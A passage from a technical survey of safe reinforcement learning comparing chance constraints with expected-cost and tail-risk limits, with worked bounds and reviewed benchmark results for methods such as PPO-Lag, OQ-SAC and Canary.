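By Markov's inequality, a mean cost of at most 0.5 guarantees that fewer than 2% of episodes exceed a budget of 25. No weaker limit on the mean guarantees this, because it would allow 2% of episodes to cost just over 25 and the rest nothing. For most other distributions, the limit is far stricter than necessary. A policy that costs 10 in every episode never exceeds the budget, yet its mean is 20 times the limit.

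Setting z to 0 in the CVaR expression, instead of to the value that minimizes it, also gives Markov's limit, so any policy that meets Markov's limit meets the CVaR limit too. Neither Markov's limit nor the Cantelli constraint implies the other. The policy with a constant cost of 10 satisfies the Cantelli constraint but fails Markov's limit. A policy with a cost of 400 in one episode in a thousand and zero otherwise has a mean cost of 0.4, which meets Markov's limit, but it fails the Cantelli constraint because its standard deviation of 12.6 puts its Cantelli bound at about 89.

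The stricter limit can also undo the statistical advantage of training on averages. If all the remaining harm comes from episodes with a cost of 26, a mean of 0.5 means one such episode in 52. About two-thirds of batches of 20 episodes would then contain no harm, and the multiplier λ would fall after each of those batches.

### Counting unsafe steps instead of cost

A safe set has no cost budget, but Boole's inequality (the union bound) can still show that an expected-cost limit implies the chance constraint. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2023) proved that a policy with an average of at most ε unsafe steps per episode satisfies the chance constraint.

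The longer violations last, the stricter the expected-cost limit is compared with the chance constraint. Suppose a collision leaves the robot in an unsafe state for 20 steps. If collisions happen in 2% of episodes, the policy just meets a chance constraint with ε = 2%, but it averages 0.4 unsafe steps per episode, while the expected-cost limit permits only 0.02. To meet that limit, the robot could collide in at most 0.1% of episodes. In general, the expected-cost limit permits a violation probability of ε divided by the average length of a violation. If only the first unsafe step in each episode counted, the cost would be the indicator cost, and the two limits would coincide.

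Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the guarantee to discounted costs, which most training software uses. The difficulty is that a discounted sum gives little weight to a violation late in the episode. They limit the discounted number of unsafe steps to a share ε/(T + 1) of the total discounted weight, where T + 1 is the number of steps, and show that the violation probability is then at most

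$$\varepsilon\,\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{-t}.$$

The factor κ is 1 without discounting and grows quickly as γ falls. For an episode of 1,000 steps and ε = 2%:

| Discount factor γ | κ | Guaranteed violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | at most 2% |
| 0.9999 | 1.05 | at most 2.1% |
| 0.999 | 1.72 | at most 3.4% |
| 0.99 | about 2,300 | no guarantee |

Dividing the limit by κ restores the 2% guarantee, but with γ = 0.99 this makes an already strict limit about 2,300 times stricter.

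Mestres and colleagues aim to limit the probability of a collision, but in practice they use the discounted version. When they trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, a cost based directly on the probability tended to stall learning, possibly because it is sparse. The discounted, summed cost gave the algorithm more to learn from, especially after they modified it to favour states well inside the safe set. They state that the two formulations aren't equivalent and that their theoretical guarantees are loose compared with the safety achieved in the experiments.

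### How much return the stricter limit can cost

Limiting unsafe steps instead of the violation probability lowers the best achievable return by at most λ̂εT/(T + 1), where λ̂ is the rate at which return rises with the permitted share of unsafe steps. This bound follows from the earlier inequality of Chen and colleagues.

The bound comes from placing the chance constraint between two limits on the average number of unsafe steps per episode. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and at most ε = 2% of them may contain an unsafe step. An average of at most 0.02 unsafe steps implies this constraint, by the union bound. The constraint in turn implies an average of at most 20, since no episode contains more than 1,000 unsafe steps. The best return under the chance constraint therefore lies between the best returns under these two average limits. The best return is a concave function of the permitted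 average, so the most it can rise when the limit is relaxed from 0.02 to 20 is its slope at 0.02 times the change in the limit, which gives the bound.

The two limits on the average differ by a factor of 1,000, so the bound can be very loose. In the earlier junction example, with returns of 10 and 20 and a 5% chance of a violation on the fast route, the best return under a chance constraint with ε = 2% was 14. The best return under the limit on unsafe steps depends on how long a violation lasts:

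| Unsafe steps per violation | Best return with at most 0.02 unsafe steps on average | Best return under the chance constraint | Upper bound on the latter from the inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 14.0 | about 4,010 |
| 20 | 10.2 | 14.0 | 210 |
| 1,000 | 10.004 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

When a violation lasts one step, there is no loss, but the inequality allows for a loss of nearly 4,000 even though no policy can earn more than 20. The inequality is exact only when a violation lasts the whole episode, which is also when the loss is greatest. When violations last 20 steps, the robot can take the fast route only 2% of the time under the stricter limit and loses almost all of the benefit.

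The bound approaches 0 as ε does, provided that λ̂ does not grow too quickly. Chen and colleagues note this condition because λ̂ depends on ε and is larger when the constraint is hard to satisfy.

Chen and colleagues tested the inequality in 2023 on a simulated agent crossing a 10 × 10 area with five obstacles. They trained policies with a range of fixed weights on safety, rewarding either the share of safe steps or the probability of an entirely safe episode, and evaluated each policy on 500 episodes. For the same share of safe episodes, the policies trained on the probability generally had higher returns, and these returns stayed below the upper bound. The gap between the two bounds narrowed as the required safety rose, but not noticeably in a variant with one obstacle and a much cruder policy, which they attribute to a larger λ̂. The experiments show that the loss can occur in a simple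 problem, but they don't give a figure that applies to other problems.

### A battery on a small power grid

Lu and Yi measured the loss in a problem small enough to solve directly. They used the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test model of a power grid with 14 connection points, or buses. A battery at bus 14 can charge or discharge at up to 12 megawatts, or stay idle. The state consists of the battery's charge level, one of four periods of the day and one of four levels of electricity demand, which gives 176 states. The reward measures operating benefit. The cost measures the overload on the most heavily loaded line. It is 0 up to the line's rated capacity, 0.5 at 25% over and 1 at 50% over or more.

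The chance constraint allows the discounted total cost to exceed 0.30 with probability at most 0.15. By Markov's inequality, keeping the mean of that cost at or below 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 is enough to satisfy the constraint.

Lu and Yi compared 145 candidate policies: one that leaves the battery idle and 144 that charge and discharge according to thresholds for demand and charge level. Although their main interest was how many samples a learner needs, they also found the best policies under the true model. Any difference between those policies comes from the limits and not from errors in learning:

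| Limit | Policies allowed | Best return |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability at most 0.15 | single candidates | 4.46376 |
| Mean cost at most 0.045 | single candidates | 4.45213 |
| Mean cost at most 0.045 | random choice of a candidate for each run | 4.45525 |

The best return under the mean limit is 0.00851, or about 0.2%, below the best return under the chance constraint, so an engineer could use Markov's inequality in this problem and lose very little return.

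The percentage is only a rough measure, because the reward is a rescaled operating cost and adding a constant to it would change the percentage without changing any policy. The difference between the best and worst candidates would be a better yardstick. The comparison also slightly favours the mean limit, because random choices between candidates were allowed only under that limit. Allowing them under the chance constraint could not have worsened its result and might have improved it. None of the candidates takes account of the remaining budget, although Lu and Yi's theory allows such policies. A violation probability of 15% is also high for a safety limit. At 1%, the permitted mean would have fallen from 0.045 to 0.003.

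In a second, artificial problem, the loss was much larger. It has eight decision points, each with a safe action that earns 0.45 and a risky one that earns between 0.72 and 0.87. Risky actions are more likely to lead to a bad state, which incurs a cost of 1 and ends the task. The discounted cost may exceed 0.50 with probability at most 0.13, which Markov's inequality guarantees if the mean is at most 0.065. With 8 million samples for each combination of state and action, the method with the chance constraint reached an average return of 4.39954. The method with the mean limit reached 3.90793, which is 11% less.

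Two features of the artificial problem explain much of the difference. First, the discounted cost of a violation is between about 0.51 and 0.95, up to almost twice the budget, so the mean limit often permits far fewer violations than the chance constraint does. Second, each time the stricter limit rules out a risky action, a large reward is lost. The method with the mean limit may also have been unable to use its full budget, because it had only 256 policies to choose from and could not mix them randomly. Neither example involves a neural network or continuous actions.

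### Chance-constrained in name

Because the translation is convenient, a method may start from a chance constraint but train on something else. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) call their algorithm chance-constrained PPO. It adjusts the power output of a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear plant to follow demand while keeping one coolant temperature above a minimum and another below a maximum.

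They begin with a true joint chance constraint, that both temperatures should stay within their limits throughout the episode with high probability. Since its gradient is intractable in their formulation, they apply the union bound twice, first over the time steps and then over the two temperature limits. Each limit now has a cost of 1 for every step outside it, and the average number of such steps must be at most δ. A final step replaces this average with a discounted one, and the constraint becomes

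$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]\;\le\;\delta\,(1-\gamma).$$

For episodes of 2,250 steps, the argument works only if γ is at least about 0.9974. With δ = 1%, the permitted discounted cost is then 0.000026, while a single unsafe step at the start of an episode has a cost of 1.

This is an expected-cost constraint, and the algorithm enforces it in nearly the same way as PPO-Lag. The policy update subtracts λ for every unsafe step, and the multiplier update uses the average discounted cost. The algorithm never uses the share of episodes with a violation. Its multipliers also can't fall, even if the policy becomes more cautious than it needs to be. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the reformulated problem is over-conservative, but the chance constraint would still hold if the trained policy met the stricter limit.

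Their results suggest that it did not. The reported violation rate of 0.0015 is the average share of time, not of episodes, that the plant spent outside a limit. Over 2,250 steps, this is about 3.4 unsafe steps per episode, and the union bound guarantees nothing unless that average is below 1. The 30 test episodes contained about 100 unsafe steps in total. These could all belong to one episode or be spread over all 30, so the share of episodes with a violation could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. The policy kept violations short on average, which may be what matters for wear on the plant, but the published figure doesn't show whether it met the chance constraint.

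The quickest way to check what any chance-constrained method limits is to look at the quantity in its multiplier or constraint update. If that quantity is a sum of step costs, the method limits an average, and any claim about probability depends on how strict the limit is and whether the trained policy meets it.

### From a probability to an average

A chance constraint implies a limit on the mean only if the cost of an episode has a maximum. For the robot the maximum is 1,000, because an episode has 1,000 steps. If at most 2% of episodes cost more than 25, the mean is at most

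$$0.98\times 25+0.02\times 1000=44.5,$$

so the policy can satisfy the chance constraint and still break an expected-cost limit of 25. To guarantee that limit through a chance constraint with ε = 2%, the engineer would have to lower the budget from 25 to 5, which brings the worst possible mean down to 24.9. Once ε is above 2.5%, no budget is low enough, because the violations alone could bring the mean to more than 25.

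A chance constraint can also allow the more harmful of two policies and rule out the other. Suppose one policy has a cost of 26 in every episode, while another has a cost of 10 in 98% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 2%. The second has the higher average cost, 29.8 against 26. But with d = 25 and ε = 2%, it satisfies the chance constraint, while the first violates it because its cost exceeds d in every episode. If some harm is unavoidable, a policy can therefore meet the limit by concentrating that harm in a few very bad episodes.

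Under a chance constraint, further cost makes no difference once an episode is over budget. A robot that exceeds its budget at step 300 therefore does best to maximise its return over the remaining 700 steps, even if it drives through every hazard.

State augmentation makes this behaviour possible. A policy that observes the remaining budget can stop acting cautiously once the budget runs out. If the policy observes only its surroundings, it has to behave the same way before and after the violation, so the caution it learned for the first 300 steps carries over to the rest. Observing the budget therefore lets the robot use it efficiently, but can also make the robot's worst episodes worse.

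An engineer can limit the high costs that a chance constraint allows by also constraining the mean. Using several chance constraints can have a similar effect, and the model of Lu and Yi allows any number of them. If at most 2% of the robot's episodes may cost more than 25, adding a limit of 0.1% on episodes that cost more than 200 lowers the highest possible mean from 44.5 to 29.3. However, compliance with the second limit is harder to estimate because it concerns much rarer events.

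### When failing is cheap

In the two-action example from *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, the controller fails as often as the constraint allows because failing has a low cost. The paper also shows this behavior in a more realistic simulation of a delivery robot.

The robot moves in a 10 × 10 area with random disturbances to its position and steering. It must have at least a 60% probability of reaching a target within 15 time steps without hitting an obstacle. Its cost is the sum of its speeds over the run, which represents battery use.

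Under the usual formulation, the controller minimises the average expense of all runs, including failures. In the Simple environment, failed runs had an average expense of 0.96 and successful ones 16.38. In most of the failed runs, the robot stayed near its starting point, because giving up on a delivery uses almost no battery. When it did set out, it took a long, cautious route, to save the permitted failures for runs that used little battery.

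In an environment with a shortcut through a narrow slit, the average cost of successful runs stayed the same as the required probability changed, so tolerating more risk did not reduce it. Only the number of robots that never set out varied.

The remedy is to minimise the expense of successful runs only. Each run gets a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies both its expense in the objective and its success in the constraint. Successful runs with positive weight must still make up at least 60% of all runs. Failed runs always have a weight of 0, so a failed run with low expense no longer lowers the objective.

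Some successful runs with very high costs also have a weight of 0. Otherwise, the controller could lower its total by turning a high-cost success into a failure. To calculate the weights, the controller has to track the cost so far, which is another use of state augmentation.

These are the average expenses over 1,000 simulated runs, with both policies computed by dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the end of the run:

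| Environment | Usual formulation: failed / successful runs | Successful runs only: failed / successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 / 16.38 | 6.85 / 16.23 |
| Simple-Slit | 0.68 / 16.23 | 6.75 / 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 / 13.30 | 6.83 / 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 / 9.21 | 4.10 / 7.04 |

With the modified objective, failures happened when the robot tried to save energy close to obstacles. Successful runs used 24% less energy in Balls and 12% less in Simple-Slit, but only 1% less in Simple. Average energy use over all runs inevitably rose in every environment, because the robot no longer saved energy by staying put.

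The improvement was less reliable with soft actor-critic than with dynamic programming. Successful runs of the learned policies had a lower cost than those of the usual formulation only in Simple (15.30 against 16.38). In Simple-Slit, the learned policy never used the slit. The paper suggests that training may have led to overly cautious routes because it started from a policy of maximum safety.

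The problem is easy to see when the required success rate is 60%. If the rate were 99.9%, the robot could give up on only one delivery in a thousand and would save very little. It would still have an incentive to use that allowance on purpose, which may be unacceptable if a failure means a crash. The modified objective removes this incentive, but it doesn't make the constraint sensitive to severity. Brushing an obstacle and hitting it at full speed both count as failures with a weight of 0.

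### Which applications suffer from which defect

An expected-cost limit is least suitable when harm comes in separate, serious events such as collisions. Tightening the limit with Markov's inequality or the union bound works best when violations are brief or only slightly over budget. The tightened limit becomes overly restrictive when a failed robot stays in an unsafe state for a long time, such as after getting stuck or falling over. Ending the episode at the first violation removes most of this excess restriction in simulation.

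A chance constraint ignores how severe a violation is. This matters most when the system keeps running after a violation and can still do more or less harm. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* gives the example of a building that reaches 26 °C in summer when it should be at 23 °C. The controller can easily bring the temperature back down, and occupants will tolerate an occasional lapse. A chance constraint would treat an afternoon at 26 °C and a week at 35 °C as equally bad, whereas a limit on the average excess would not. Severity also matters for an overloaded power line, which may survive a few per cent of excess current for a while but not 50%.

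An aircraft crash leaves no later behaviour to control, and whether a crash happens matters more than how severe it is. A limit on the probability of a crash suits this case, but the objective has to be chosen carefully. If an airline minimises average fuel use over all flights, including those that crash, the controller gets credit for the fuel that a crashed aircraft never burned. The same mistake can arise in reinforcement learning when each step has a negative reward and a failure ends the episode, because failing early then raises the return. The simulated robot among hazards doesn't have this problem, because it earns positive rewards for progress and misses out on them if it stops.

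## What expected-cost methods leave in the worst episodes

An expected-cost limit allows both frequent small overruns and rare severe ones. Most published results give only the mean cost, so we can't tell from them whether PPO-Lag and similar methods produce either kind.

### What papers usually report

Tetteh and Fleming point out that evaluations on Safety-Gymnasium commonly report aggregate cost without showing how cost varies between episodes. Even some methods that train against the tail do this. For instance, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* adjusts its multiplier using the CVaR of recent episodes, but its main benchmark results are mean costs. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) are an exception. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, they study policies that adapt to new tasks without retraining and ask separately how often each method goes over budget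 and by how much.

A reported "violation frequency" may not be the probability that an episode exceeds the cost limit. *CSPO* (2026) uses the term for the share of training epochs, after the first 30% of training, in which the average cost exceeded the limit. A policy that goes slightly over the limit in almost every episode can therefore have a violation frequency of zero, if its remaining episodes keep the average within the limit.

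The documentation of OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, shows the costs of individual episodes over 10 million training steps and five random seeds. PPO-Lag produced larger extremes than its PID version. But the plots leave out every point more than three standard deviations from the mean. If 99% of episodes had a cost of 0 and 1% had a cost of 400, the mean would be 4 and the standard deviation about 40. The cut-off would then be near 123, and the plot would omit every harmful episode.

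### Five algorithms on three navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming instead tested policies after training. They trained each one for a million steps with a budget of 25, then ran it for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a new layout each time. During these tests the policy acted deterministically, taking the mean of its action distribution rather than sampling from it. They estimated CVaR as the mean cost of the ten worst episodes and called a policy tail-safe if that estimate was at most 25.

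The first comparison covers PPO-Lag, the Lagrangian versions of TRPO and soft actor-critic (TRPO-Lag and SAC-Lag), CPO, and FOCOPS, another expected-cost method. The tasks are PointGoal1, a harder version called PointGoal2, and PointButton1, in which the robot must press the right button while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles. The last column in the table below is calculated from the two before it.

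| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Mean of worst tenth | Mean of other nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lag | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lag | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lag | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lag | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
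| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lag | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lag | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

No entry is tail-safe, and the worst tenth of episodes costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. PPO-Lag's mean cost was more than twice the limit. The other nine tenths of its episodes averaged 36, so it would have missed the limit even without its ten worst episodes. CPO met the limit with a mean cost of 19, but nearly three-quarters of that cost came from the worst tenth. Only CPO's result fits the paper's title, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*.

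Missing the mean limit is a failure of training, and longer training may fix some of it. On the speed-limited HalfCheetah task, PPO-Lag had a mean cost of 548 in this study after a million steps, which allow only 50 updates of λ at 20,000 steps per iteration. Spoor and colleagues measured 22.3 after 35 million steps. *CRAX* (2026), another benchmark, trains for 500 million steps, as do Tomilin and colleagues, whose PPO-Lag agents mostly stayed near their limit. The deterministic test may also account for some of the excess cost, because λ responds to the cost of a policy that samples its actions. Longer training may not be enough on PointGoal1, where none of the methods Spoor and colleagues tested appears to have met a limit of 25 on average.

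An expected-cost constraint allows a policy to have a costly tail if its mean cost is acceptable. The clearest cases come from PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box to a goal. SAC-Lag's cost averaged 8 over all episodes and 76 over the worst tenth. OQ-SAC, a tail-aware method that Tetteh and Fleming assembled themselves, averaged 20 overall and 204 over the worst tenth, so practically all of its cost fell in a tenth of its episodes. Neither method earned any return, and CPO earned only 2.9 on a task where other methods earned 25. The navigation results therefore contain no useful policy that meets the mean limit, so they can't show how bad such a policy's worst episodes would be.

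### Thirty-eight runs with stricter constraints

Tetteh and Fleming next tried four families of stronger or tail-aware constraints in 29 runs on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1. Each run used a different configuration and one random seed.

Thirteen runs used feasibility gating, in which a critic predicts whether the robot is heading for a violation. In the simplest version, the policy is trained to maximise return where the critic predicts no violation, and only to reduce the predicted danger elsewhere. Four runs used the method of *Saute RL*, which penalises the robot once its budget runs out.

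Another twelve runs kept SAC-Lag's ordinary cost critic but adjusted λ using a tail estimate from the costs of the ten latest training episodes, either their CVaR or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The CVaR estimate is very noisy because the worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode. The last nine runs replaced the cost critic with one that predicts 32 quantiles of the future cost. The policy is then penalized for the predicted tail cost of each action in each state, which should let it be cautious only where necessary.

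None of this worked. The 100-episode test covered seventeen PointGoal1 policies, including one trained without a constraint. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell towards zero, but the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. Among the methods with a multiplier, only those with λ close to zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far over the limit. On PointButton1, return was near zero at every setting, and the cost of the worst tenth was between 200 and 420.

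Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may occupy the places the robot has to pass through, so that penalising hazards also discourages the task. This could explain the lost return, but not the high costs in the worst episodes. On PointGoal1, a robot that starts on clear ground and never moves has zero return and zero cost. The heavily penalised policies did worse than that, so training had failed to find even this safe policy. The cost curves show that in OQ-SAC's worst navigation episodes, cost built up over a large part of the run. An overcautious robot that stops or moves slowly inside a hazard would produce this pattern, though the study doesn't test that explanation. The results look more like a failure of optimisation than proof that no safe and useful policy exists.

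*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, whose method OQ-SAC adapts, used a version of PointGoal1 with 400 steps and a limit of 10, which keeps the limit per step the same. After 5 million training steps, averaged over ten runs, its policy had a return of 32.8 and a cost of 10.0 in the worst quarter of episodes. SAC-Lag had a return of 35.1 and a cost of 31.0 in the worst quarter. These results aren't directly comparable with those for the worst tenth, because the worst quarter is an easier target and the modified simulator covers more time per step. They do suggest that five times as much training can bring a large part of the tail down to the limit with little loss of return.

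### Locomotion tasks

The four locomotion tasks went much better. The robot has a cost of 1 at every step in which it exceeds a speed threshold, and the budget is again 25. OQ-SAC combines a critic that predicts quantiles of the cost with exploration that favours promising, uncertain actions. Its λ stays fixed at a value chosen for each task. Most entries are averages of three runs, and OQ-SAC on Walker2d has five:

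| Task | OQ-SAC: return / mean cost / worst tenth | SAC-Lag: return / mean cost / worst tenth | PPO-Lag: return / mean cost / worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 / 0 | 3,255 / 308 / 597 | 3,146 / 548 / 581 |
| Hopper | 877 / 0.1 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 70 / 97 | 517 / 7.5 / 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 2.9 / 6.1 | 171 / 4.1 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 2.4 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 1.6 / 6.8 | 551 / 52 / 54 |

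OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The fifth Walker2d run had a cost of 28.3 in its worst tenth of episodes. SAC-Lag was tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d, although it constrains only the average cost.

On each task, at least one PPO-Lag run wasn't tail-safe. On Hopper and Ant, that run must still have met the mean limit, because the three runs' mean costs on each task add up to less than 25. These are the study's only definite cases of PPO-Lag being safe on average but unsafe in the tail. They are mild, since the published standard deviations imply that the cost in the worst tenth of episodes was at most about 45 on Hopper and 28 on Ant.

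Tail-aware training wasn't necessary for tail safety. When Tetteh and Fleming made OQ-SAC penalise the average predicted cost instead of its tail, it remained tail-safe in all three runs on both HalfCheetah and Hopper, and its return on Hopper rose from 877 to 1,246. They also trained the Lagrangian methods with cost limits of 10 and 5 but still tested them against a limit of 25. On Hopper, a training limit of 5 made both methods tail-safe, with returns of 1,000 for SAC-Lag and 1,319 for PPO-Lag. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lag was tail-safe with a training limit of 10 but earned only 1,693, and PPO-Lag was not tail-safe at any of the limits tested. Each of these Lagrangian results comes from a single run.

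*PPO-EAL* (2026) also found that a Lagrangian version of PPO could meet strict limits in locomotion, with violation rates no higher than 1%, 0.1% and 0.005% for three constraints. Rates that low are probably shares of time steps, so they are a poor measure of the share of episodes with a violation.

The contrast is probably because the cost in locomotion depends on the robot's own speed, which varies little between episodes once a policy has settled into a gait. A policy that stays under the threshold in one episode will usually do so in the others. In navigation, each new layout can put a hazard somewhere the policy handles badly.

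### Safe, high-return episodes and the number of hazards

Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that tail control requires frequent episodes that are both safe and high in return. In tests of 200 episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d, and the median return of those episodes was above 2,900. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but they made up only 7% of the total.

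The explanation is partly circular. If the worst tenth of episodes averages at most 25, more than 90% of episodes must be within budget, so a tail-safe policy with a good average return has frequent safe, high-return episodes almost by definition. To predict anything, the measure would have to come from an ordinary policy before anyone tried to control its tail. A simple version of that test fails, because SAC-Lag went over ten times the budget in 85 of 200 episodes on HalfCheetah, where OQ-SAC later removed the tail, but in only six of 200 on PointButton1, where no method removed it. Tetteh and Fleming note that HalfCheetah's costs fall into separate low and high clusters, while PointButton1's are spread out. They present this as an association and don't claim that frequent safe episodes are necessary or sufficient.

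They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one OQ-SAC run for each number and λ held at 0.06:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return of those episodes | Mean cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

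The tail grows with the number of hazards, apart from the odd result for two hazards. No setting was tail-safe, so the experiment doesn't show a change from a controllable tail to an uncontrollable one. It also used only one penalty strength. A larger λ might have made the robot tail-safe with a single hazard, where there is plenty of room to go around it.

Whether a policy passes also depends on the criterion. With one hazard, ten of the 100 episodes went over budget, and those ten had an average cost of 40.9. The policy therefore fails the CVaR test, but on these 100 episodes it just meets a chance constraint with ε = 10%. With so few episodes, the true violation probability could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The policy for two hazards meets the same chance constraint more easily, with six violations, but those six had an average cost of at least 177, and the robot achieved nothing.

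Other weaknesses affect the whole study. Each CVaR estimate rests on ten episodes, so a single episode that costs 500 instead of 100 raises it by 40. Most entries average three runs, and the paper sets no threshold for how much return a policy may lose and still count as useful. On each locomotion task, at least one method controlled the tail, but no method did so on any navigation task. The difference could come from the pattern of costs, the random layouts, the robot's limited view of the hazards or something else that separates the two groups.

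### How often PPO-Lag goes over budget

Two earlier papers from other groups counted how many episodes exceeded the cost limit on three Safety Gym-based tasks, in which a robot visits a series of goals while avoiding obstacles. In *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), PPO-Lag kept its mean cost near the limit of 15 over ten runs per task, yet about 35% of episodes exceeded the limit. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported similar results with five runs. The mean was again close to 15, but more than 30% of episodes exceeded the limit, and the costliest tenth went well over it.

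These papers include a case that is missing from Tetteh and Fleming's navigation results. PPO-Lag learned the tasks, with the highest return in the 2022 comparison, and roughly met its mean limit, but about a third of its episodes were still over budget. Both papers propose rival methods, so there was little reason to look for a PPO-Lag setting with fewer violations. Neither paper reports the average cost of the worst episodes, so the violations, though frequent, could be small.

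Violations were usually large in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used PPO-Lag as a baseline there, again with a budget of 25 and a million training steps. They also tested PPO-Lag on a Bullet Safety-Gym task in which a car has to reach a goal among puddles and a moving obstacle.

| Task | Runs | Test episodes | Cost above 25 | Cost above 100 |
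|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 150 | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 250 | 32.8% | 26.0% |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 500 | 39.2% | 31.6% |
| Bullet car task | 6 | 1,200 | 20.8% | 13.2% |

About four in five of the MetaDrive episodes that went over budget cost more than four times the budget. But PPO-Lag also missed its mean limit of 25 on two of the tasks. On one, 31.6% of episodes cost more than 100, so the mean must be above 31.6, and on Medium it must be above 26. The rates for MetaDrive Easy and the Bullet task are compatible with a mean below 25. Such rates can also vary a good deal between sets of runs. When Tetteh and Fleming trained a variant of PPO-Lag twice with the same settings, the share of episodes above 100 differed by about 7 to 8 percentage points.

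### A test that would settle the question

The missing experiment would first train PPO-Lag policies until they meet their mean limit and do the task well, which would probably take tens of millions of steps. It would then run each policy for thousands of new episodes, sampling actions as in training, and report return, mean cost, violation probability and the average cost of the worst 10% and 1% of episodes. If the mean limit holds but the worst episodes are still many times over budget, the problem is the constraint rather than the training.

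Tangri and Calliess provide a model for part of this design. They used 30 runs per method and subtracted the variation that chance would produce when counting a limited number of episodes. This gave an estimate of how much the violation probability itself changed late in training. The same correction would show how much PPO-Lag runs really differ from one another.

Separating the effect of task type from that of cost pattern requires different environments. One environment could give the navigation robot the same layout in every episode, and another could use random shoves to push a running robot over its speed limit in a small share of episodes. If the tail becomes controllable in the first and uncontrollable in the second, then variation between episodes makes it uncontrollable, not navigation itself. Each environment would need to be tested with a full range of penalties, so that the effect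 of a badly chosen λ isn't mistaken for an uncontrollable tail.

The comparison also has to guard against policies that are safe because they do nothing. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) proposes an average safe goal rate, a single score meant to avoid balancing return against cost. It would be a useful addition, but it can't show whether the failures were small overruns or long stretches in a hazard, so the comparison would still have to include the distribution of costs.

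## Whether training against rare violations works, and what it costs in return

In most published tests, methods that train against rare violations have lowered the violation probability, but they have often greatly reduced the return as well. It is harder to tell how much of either effect comes from the kind of constraint, because the methods also differ in how strict their limits are, how they update the policy and how well their settings suit the task.

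### Meeting a 2% limit

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary, the method built on Cantelli's inequality, in three environments with ε = 2%. In EcoAnt, the cost of each step is half the squared size of the action, so the robot drains its battery faster when it works its joints harder. In IcyLake, each visit to an icy square adds a cost of 1. The cost budgets are 150 for EcoAnt, 100 for PointGoal and 5.5 for IcyLake.

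The other methods were PPO without a constraint, CPO with an indicator cost, and two methods with CVaR limits, CPPO and CVaR-CPO. Each had 30 training runs per environment. The violation probabilities and returns below are averages over the second half of training, and a run counts as within the limit if its average violation probability is at most 2%:

| Environment | Method | Violation probability | Runs within the limit | Return |
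|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CPO, indicator cost | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO, indicator cost | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
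| PointGoal | PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CPO, indicator cost | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.0 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake | PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.0 |

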